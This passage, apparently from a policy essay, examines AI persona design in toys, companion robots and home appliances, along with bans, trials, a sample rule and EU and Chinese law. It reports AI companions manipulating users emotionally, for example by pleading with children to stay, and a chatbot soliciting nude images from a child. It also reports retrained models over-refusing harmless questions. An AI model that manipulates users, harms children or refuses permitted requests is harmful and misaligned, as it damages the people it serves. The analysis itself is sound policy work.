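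California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 867 on September 10, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making or selling toys that include a "companion chatbot" until January 1, 2031. The restrictions start on January 1, 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). An earlier version covered toys for anyone under 18, but the final version lowered the age limit to 16.

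California's law comes close to requiring persona minimization in toys. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. So a plastic dinosaur that answered questions about fossils in a neutral voice and kept no memory of each child might well remain legal.

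This fits the evidence on how toys respond to goodbyes better than the evidence that they tell children where to find knives. Hochul justified New York's ban mainly by what the toys say to children, including "explicit talk". But a toy dinosaur with a neutral persona could also tell a child where to find knives if its model were badly filtered, and California's ban might not cover it. Lawmakers worried about both problems need to regulate what toys say as well as the characters they present.

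Age labels may also cause problems. Daily Voice reports that campaigners who wrote to Amazon and eBay in November found many sellers marketing their toys to three-year-olds but listing them for ages 16 to 18. California's definition partly addresses this because it covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16, so a seller who advertises a toy to toddlers can't easily claim it is for adults.

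### Does a ban prevent the research that would justify it?

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued against California's bill while the legislature was considering it. He mainly objects that researchers know very little about AI toys and would know no more in 2031 after a four-year ban. He argues that researchers can observe a child's reactions over an afternoon in a laboratory, but they need the toys in homes to learn the effects of a year of ordinary use.

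Hinduja also thinks scrutiny works better than prohibition. PIRG exposed Kumma, and FoloToy fixed it within weeks. A ban would treat that company the same as one that ignored the problem, which would remove a reason to invest in safety. It also would not cover the chatbots on phones and tablets, which reach far more children. In his national survey with Justin Patchin, three in five US teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those reported at least one harmful experience.

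Kumma is a good example, and the 2026 retest strengthened it. But Alilo faced the same scrutiny and failed again. Scrutiny also depends on someone testing the toys. The campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone, and at seven toys a year PIRG would need over seven years to test them all once. The survey of teenagers is weaker evidence about toys for three-year-olds, because few three-year-olds have their own phone.

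Hinduja's argument about attachment is less convincing. He points out that children have always loved stuffed animals, that psychologists regard this as healthy, and that the new problem is what the toy says. But a child makes up an ordinary bear's feelings and can decide that the bear doesn't mind staying home. Miko 3 expresses feelings that the child didn't make up, and these encourage the child to stay with it. Better filtering of dangerous subjects wouldn't remove that encouragement.

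Supporters of the bans reply that a pause gives lawmakers time to write proper rules. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's bill, describes the pause as time to build "a robust regulatory framework". But writing good rules takes evidence, and neither law requires anyone to collect it. According to LegiPlex (2026), New York's original bill ordered state agencies to study the toys' educational value, their risks to child development and the effectiveness of parental controls within four years, but the amended version dropped the study.

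Neither law exempts research. A New York university that built a prototype and lent it to families might count as manufacturing and distributing a chatbot toy, although the attorney general would have to treat the university as an operator to sue it.

Still, open sale doesn't produce research by itself. Shops had been selling these toys for some time when Hinduja wrote that researchers knew very little about them. Scientists can also keep working in the other 48 states, and the bans may help them by letting them compare similar families on either side of a state border. His objection is therefore a better argument for amending the bans than for abandoning them. A state could allow and fund supervised trials, and let a toy back on sale once it had passed. That would also restore the incentive that he says a ban removes. Hinduja reports that the Cambridge researchers wanted something similar: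 enforceable standards, testing with children before release, and clear labels.

### Robots for older people

Companion robots for older people have better evidence, partly because one of them, PARO, is easier to test fairly. PARO is a robotic baby seal that costs about $6,000. It moves, makes seal-like sounds and responds to touch, but it doesn't speak, so its persona consists entirely of apparent feelings.

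Wendy Moyle and colleagues published the largest trial in 2017, with funding from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. They studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes and randomly assigned each home to one of three conditions. In some homes, participants spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In others, they spent the same time with a PARO whose robotic features were switched off, and in the rest they received their usual care.

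The switched-off seal provides a comparison that most studies of personas lack, the same product with the character removed. In video recordings, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. But the working seal did better than the switched-off one only at engaging residents, who looked at it and talked to it more. The three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire.

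Much of the benefit seems to have come from having something soft to hold. The character also added engagement, which matters for a person who spends much of the day unstimulated. The care home can decide whether that is worth $6,000, given that a plush seal costs far less.

A smaller New Zealand trial, published by Hayley Robinson and colleagues in 2013, had more encouraging results on loneliness. Among 40 residents of a care facility, those who had sessions with PARO over 12 weeks became less lonely than those who didn't. The trial had no comparison group with a switched-off seal, so the company of other people at the sessions may explain some of the improvement.

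ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, is closer to the talking devices elsewhere in the home. It starts conversations, suggests activities and reminds people to take their medicine. New York's Office for the Aging has given it to hundreds of older residents, and in 2023 it reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users. This figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because it had no comparison group and came from the agency that chose and distributed the robot. People who disliked ElliQ had good reason to drop out, and those who stayed might also have felt better if a person had phoned them regularly instead.

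A good trial would copy the PARO design, giving one group ElliQ, another a plain device with the same reminders and activities, and a third a weekly call. If ElliQ reduced loneliness more than the plain device did, the result would be the strongest argument yet for a talking persona. New York is well placed to run this trial because it already gives out the robots.

Deception is also harder to dismiss here than with a washing machine. An adult who jokes with Wanda knows she is a machine, but someone with advanced dementia may believe the seal is alive. Some families will think the comfort justifies the mistake, and others will find it undignified. The trials can't settle that disagreement, but they can measure how much comfort the seal brings.

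### When the maker closes

People can still be attached to a device when the company that made it closes. In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of a $799 children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing after an investment fell through. Moxie relied on the company's servers for conversation, so it would soon stop working. Some parents posted videos of their children crying as they said goodbye to the robot. Embodied later released software that let technically capable owners run Moxie from a computer at home.

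Appliance makers go out of business too, but a washing machine that loses its voice can still wash. A companion device that loses its voice no longer serves its purpose, and an isolated person may lose the voice they hear most often. The harm is greater when the product is good, because people grieve only for a robot they liked.

Makers can prepare for this fairly cheaply. If conversation cost a company $2 a month per robot (an invented figure), funding a year's notice would cost $24 per robot, or about 3% of Moxie's price. The company would have to keep that money where its creditors couldn't reach it, since a firm running out of cash will otherwise spend it. Before closing, it could also publish the software for owners to run at home, which Embodied managed only afterwards.

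The same loss can occur when a subscription ends, even if the company stays in business. If a companion stops talking when a payment card expires, its maker has a lot of power over anyone who has come to depend on it.

### A companion's character in a car

In October 2025 a Toronto mother, Farah Nasser, told CBC News that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had asked her 12-year-old son to send nude pictures. He had been talking to it in the family's Tesla about soccer players. The children had chosen a personality called "Gork", which the menu described as a "lazy male". Nasser said the adult content setting was off, though she hadn't turned on the children's mode.

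This is one family's account, and it doesn't establish that the personality caused the request. A language model with weak safeguards might have made the same request in a plain voice, as Kumma's failures suggest. But a character written to be crude or careless makes a model more likely to answer crudely. The maker also has more testing to do, because it has to check every personality.

A parent who buys a talking bear has at least decided to let a child talk to it, whereas Nasser's family bought a car that came with a character. Drivers benefit from asking for directions aloud, but they don't need a lazy male persona for that. A car that carries children could reasonably start in the children's mode and stay in it until an adult switches it off.

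### When a companion's character is justified

A companion character provides company, a real benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of a persona, which Gork didn't offer in the car. But wanting company doesn't justify everything a maker puts into a companion. This is clearest when the user's interests conflict with the maker's, such as when the child wants to leave, the subscription lapses or the maker runs out of money. A bear that wishes the child fun with their friends is still a good companion, so pleading with the child to stay serves someone else's interests.

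The benefit should also show up against a version with less character. PARO, a robot seal, did better than a plush seal on engagement but not on most of the other measures. Without a comparison like this, a maker can't tell how much its robot's personality contributes to the benefit.

How much evidence a company should need before selling a companion device depends on who will use it. A healthy 75-year-old can try ElliQ for a month, find it irritating and send it back, so a company could reasonably sell it on modest evidence. A three-year-old can't judge whether a toy's sadness is real or where a secret told to it goes, and someone with dementia may not be able to either. For these users, a company should have to test the persona before selling it, with the people who will live with it and for longer than an afternoon.

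## What a default of minimal persona would require

A company that sells talking bears for toddlers can reasonably spend months testing them, but few dishwasher makers would do the same. A workable rule for ordinary appliances would let makers skip such testing if they kept the device plain, and would state in advance what they had to show before giving it a persona.

### Five instruments compared

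A government, or a company writing its own policy, has five main instruments to choose from.

| Instrument | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Only what bad reviews and returns discourage | Nothing up front | Every cue on the ladder, including guilt |
| A notice that the user is talking to AI | Mistaking the device for a person | A spoken sentence that people soon ignore | The effects of a character on people who know it is a machine |
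| Styles the user can select | An unwanted character, if the owner changes the setting | Writing and testing every style | Owners who never look, and the maker's choice of standard style |
| A plain default with opt-in | A character that nobody in the home chose | Some enjoyment, for people who never turn it on | Guests, children, and lonely owners who opt in |
| A ban by product type | Any character on the listed products | Useful characters, and research on them | Products just outside the definition |

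The best argument against a rule is that nobody has shown that talking dishwashers do much harm. But people replace dishwashers only every ten years, so market pressure works slowly.

Few dishwasher owners need a notice telling them that they are talking to a machine, and a persona can still affect people who know this. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,101 people chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. The researchers told everyone that the chatbot was an AI system. People still gave the version prompted to behave in humanlike ways an average of 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.25 for the version prompted to do so rarely. Because every participant was given the notice, the experiment doesn't show whether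 notices have an effect.

Selectable styles help people who know what they want. According to Amazon, an Alexa owner can switch styles by saying "Alexa, change your personality style". But the maker still decides how the device behaves for everyone who never asks for a change.

Bans like those on chatbot toys make the most sense when users can't judge a character for themselves. They fit appliances less well because they would also rule out characters that help people use the machine.

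For ordinary appliances, a plain default with an opt-in persona looks like the best of the five options. People who want the persona can still have it, and a regulator could easily relax the default if better evidence arrived. The default's effect depends on how many people change it.

### Why defaults matter

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein measured how defaults affect a more serious decision. They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors after moving to a new state.

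| Starting position | Share who ended up as donors |
|---|---|
| Not a donor unless they opted in | 42% |
| A donor unless they opted out | 82% |
| No default, so they had to choose | 79% |

So 42% of people changed the first default and only 18% changed the second, although the choice was the same.

The last row is awkward for supporters of a plain default. If the three groups had similar wishes, nearly half of the willing donors were lost when they had to opt in, while almost everyone who would have refused still did so when they had to opt out. If personas worked the same way, a plain default would mainly deprive people of a persona they would have liked, while a lively default would leave very few people with one they didn't want.

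That parallel may not hold. People were answering a hypothetical question put to them, whereas an appliance owner has to know that a setting exists and look for it. People also care less about a dishwasher's manner than about organ donation, so more of them would probably keep whichever default they were given. The number of customers who have changed Alexa's style would be much better evidence, but Amazon hasn't disclosed it.

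Still, the experiment suggests that asking owners directly would be better than hiding the setting in a menu. The device could ask once during setup whether the owner wants a character, with neither answer preselected, and keep the minimal persona if the owner skips the question.

### A sample specification

A usable rule must be specific enough for a maker and an outside tester to reach the same conclusion about whether a device complies. This sample rule covers embedded devices and uses the five-step ladder of cues. Toys and companion devices would need separate rules.

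1. As sold, the device may use tones, lights, plain spoken status and free conversation in neutral language (steps 0 to 2). It may say "I" where avoiding the word would be awkward. The maker doesn't have to justify any of this.
2. The maker may offer a name, a distinctive voice or a temperament (step 3) as an option. The device asks about it once, during setup, and doesn't raise the subject again.
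3. The maker may ship a step 3 cue already switched on only if it has evidence that the cue helps people do the device's job. The same applies to having the device bring up past events in conversation.
4. In every setting, the maker must prevent the device from claiming feelings, making the user feel guilty, asking the user to stay, or appealing to a relationship.
5. The device drops any character when it reports a fault or danger, takes an order, or asks for personal information.
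6. The maker repeats its checks whenever it changes the language model or adds a function.

The evidence for clause 3 should come from a trial of the same device with and without the cue. The maker would choose a measure beforehand, such as the share of owners who fix a problem without calling for service, and would also check that people don't follow wrong advice more often. If 80% of owners succeed without the cue, the maker would need about 200 households per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 90% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a rise to 85% would take about 900 per version.

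A large company can afford to run a trial. A small company cannot, but it could still offer the character as an option under clause 2 without one.

Enjoyment doesn't count as evidence under clause 3, because people who expect to enjoy a character can choose it under clause 2.

Some people will reasonably object that clause 4 overrides adults who would happily choose a dishwasher that says it missed them, since an adult can treat the line as a joke. But guests and children would hear it too, and the appliance works just as well without it. A more permissive version could allow obvious jokes about feelings and prohibit only lines that pressure someone, though testers would then have to decide what counts as an obvious joke.

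### One complaint, four replies

Suppose an owner tells a dishwasher, "The glasses are still dirty." The machine can sense that its rinse aid has run out, but it has no camera to check the glasses.

| Step | Reply | Cue added | Under the sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Rinse aid empty." | A voice | Allowed |
| 2 | "The rinse aid is empty, which can leave glasses cloudy. If there's food on them, check the filter." | Conversation that responds to the complaint | Allowed |
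| 3 | "Duncan here. Glasses, my old enemy! The rinse aid is empty, which can leave them cloudy. If there's food on them, check the filter." | A name and a temperament | Only if the owner chose it or the maker has evidence |
| 4 | "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible. After all our dinners together, I hate to let you down. The rinse aid is empty, which can leave glasses cloudy. If there's food on them, check the filter. Please don't go back to washing by hand." | Claimed feelings, a shared past, guilt and a plea to stay | Prohibited |

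Step 2 adds useful information to step 1, which only reports a sensor reading, so an owner with food stuck to the glasses would buy rinse aid that doesn't help. Steps 3 and 4 repeat the advice from step 2 without improving it. At a normal speaking pace, the step 2 reply takes about 7 seconds and the step 4 reply about 17.

A tester would also have to decide whether to allow phrases like "Sorry about that". Most people treat this as politeness, but one participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry" because AI systems don't feel things. The simplest solution is for a plain device to leave out apologies and give only the relevant information, such as a message about rinse aid.

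### How a tester could check a device

Díaz and colleagues noted in 2025 that the industry had no accepted standards for humanlike features or for evaluating them. Two research tools could provide part of a test.

Cheng and colleagues' measure of human-like tone compares how probable a text is after phrases like "he said" with how probable it is after phrases like "it said". The score is a logarithm, so 0.08 means the text is about 1.08 times as probable after the human phrases. A tester could ask the dishwasher several hundred common questions and compare its average score with that of plain reference answers. This would be quick and cheap, and testers who used the same replies would get nearly the same result.

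The researchers checked the measure against four students, who each judged 600 texts. The students agreed substantially on which texts sounded human, and the measure's scores were significantly related to their judgments. These results support using the measure to compare large sets of replies, but they are weaker evidence for using it to judge a single sentence.

It also has limitations. The researchers tested it only on English, and the language model behind it mainly reflects American usage. It scores only the first 300 characters of a reply, or roughly 50 words, so it could miss a device that gives dry advice and then pleads with the owner at the end. It also measures tone rather than meaning, so "This unit experiences distress when unused" might well score as impersonal even though it attributes a feeling to the device.

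Ibrahim and colleagues' test looks at what the system says over a whole conversation. It works in four stages:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each one to eight situations, such as planning a trip or talking to a friend. This gave them 960 openings.
2. One language model played the user and exchanged five pairs of messages with the system under test.
3. Three other models judged each reply for 13 humanlike behaviors, including claims of emotion, empathy and references to a relationship. Each model judged every reply three times, and its most common answer became its verdict.
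4. The test recorded a behavior as present if at least two of the three models found it. A simple count covered a fourteenth behavior, the use of words like "I".

Devices need to be tested in long conversations because one that behaves well at first may become humanlike later, and single-question tests would miss much of this. For nine of the 14 humanlike behaviors studied, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. A humanlike reply also made another one more likely in the next turn.

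Models judge some behaviors less reliably than others. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the models' combined labels with those of human raters, using a precision score in which 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.64 for empathy and 1.00 for explicit references to a relationship between the user and the AI. People also found empathy hard to judge, and two raters agreed on it only 56% of the time.

The perfect score offers limited reassurance because explicit references to a relationship were so rare that a judge could do well by nearly always answering "absent". The human raters agreed on this behavior 96% of the time but scored only 0.10 on a scale that adjusts for chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Clause 4 prohibits behavior that will probably be just as rare on a dishwasher, so a tester should have people read every reply that the models flag and a random sample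 of the rest.

If a tester found no pleas to stay in 960 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 960, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if a maker's million dishwashers each held 50 conversations a year, about 156,000 of those conversations would include a plea. The tester should therefore concentrate on the situations most likely to produce one, such as when an owner is lonely, refuses a service plan or threatens to buy another brand.

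Neither tool assesses the voice, so people would have to judge recordings separately. An outside tester can do most of this work with a shop-bought machine.

### How the rule could fail

A maker could follow the specification and still sell a device with a noticeable character, because the language model's manner may show through. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four systems, all now old, and each affirmed the user's feelings or views in more than half of its messages. Prompting Gemini to show fewer humanlike behaviors reduced them, but people still rated that version 3.25 out of 5 for human-likeness. The supplier can also change the model's manner in an update that the dishwasher maker didn't request, which is the reason for clause 6.

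A natural-sounding voice is also a cue, even when the words are plain. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a realistic voice led to more emotional trust in an assistant and a stronger sense of social presence than a synthetic one. An obviously robotic voice would reduce this effect, but some owners might find it harder to understand or unpleasant to hear every day. Step 2 of the sample rule accepts any clear voice, so some of the effect remains.

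Plain speech might also make a device sound more authoritative. Cheng and colleagues scored replies for social status by comparing how well they fit after verbs like "commanded" and "pleaded". Less human-like replies tended to have higher status scores (a correlation of −0.80). In separate conversations where a language model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, the more convincing replies were less warm and less intimate. If an owner takes a flat "Check the filter" as expert advice, removing the Duncan persona may not make them more careful.

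That evidence is indirect, since the status scores measure the text, not what readers did. It also conflicts with the experiment in which a warm manner made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. A maker can reduce the risk either way by having the device say what it doesn't know. "This machine can't see the glasses, so the filter is a guess" is plain without sounding authoritative.

The device's job can change too. Suppose the maker sends out an update that lets a dishwasher that only gave low-stakes advice spend the owner's money on tablets. If the owner had turned Duncan on for the jokes, Duncan would now also be selling tablets. Clause 5 removes the character at the moment of sale, but the character could still charm the owner in the minutes before. A stricter rule would require the device to turn the character off after such an update and ask the owner to choose again.

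Finally, owners may find the plain version curt and stop using it. Cheng and colleagues first tried prompting a model to be less human-like, but people disliked the results, calling them "mechanical" or "robotic". Retraining worked better, but on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share for which the model preferred a proper answer to a refusal fell from 74% to 49%. An owner who asks how to kill the smell in the drain needs an answer, so a tester should check for unnecessary refusals as well as tone.

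A device can speak plainly without being rude. Cheng and colleagues give "State your query" as an example of a greeting with little human tone, but a dishwasher doesn't need to greet anyone.

### What the law requires in the EU

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. National authorities handle most enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

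The Commission has also written guidelines on how to apply the duty. When it approved the text on July 20, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The translations are now available, and the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, describes the guidelines as adopted.

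In the July text, the European Commission (2026) lists AI in home appliances as an obvious case if its functions are limited to operating the appliance and helping people use it. A dishwasher with an assistant limited to those functions therefore needs no notice. The duty to give notice does cover voice assistants in general and robotic pets that closely resemble real animals. A refrigerator that also reports the weather and controls other devices would probably lose the exemption.

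The exemption may be narrower than that example suggests. The Commission also says that companies can't call an interaction obvious if the users include children, older people or others for whom it is less clear. Many homes with dishwashers include such people. The Commission also considers the AI less obvious when its voice sounds human, and Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says that a robotic voice can help show that the user is talking to a machine. Makers that want to avoid giving a notice therefore have a legal reason to choose a less human-sounding voice.

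Where a notice is necessary, a spoken line such as "This is an AI-powered assistant" would do. A tone, a sentence in the terms and conditions, or the word "assistant" alone isn't enough. One notice before a person's first conversation is usually sufficient, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions or systems that talk to children. A kitchen device can't easily detect when a guest is speaking to it for the first time, so adding a permanent label to the casing would be sensible.

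An AI agent that makes purchases, like the dishwasher that orders tablets, must also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when they authorize the purchase.

None of these duties limits the persona itself. Duncan could beg an owner not to wash by hand and still comply with Article 50, as long as the owner knew that Duncan was a machine. Other EU laws, such as those on consumer protection, also apply.

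### What the law requires in China

China regulates the persona more directly. Five government agencies published rules on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that they cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and simulate human personality traits and ways of thinking.

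An analysis in Just Security describes the main duties. Article 8 prohibits companies from catering to users so much that users become emotionally dependent, and from emotionally manipulating them into decisions against their own interests. Article 10 requires privacy safeguards and warnings about overdependence. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to provide other human-like services to children under 14.

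A December 2025 draft also barred emotional companionship services from obstructing users who wanted to leave, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

A dishwasher at step 2 almost certainly falls outside the Chinese rules because it offers no emotional interaction. Duncan at step 4 might fall within them, depending on how regulators interpret "sustained". Just Security finds considerable ambiguity in the rules, but a maker can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the dishwasher plain.
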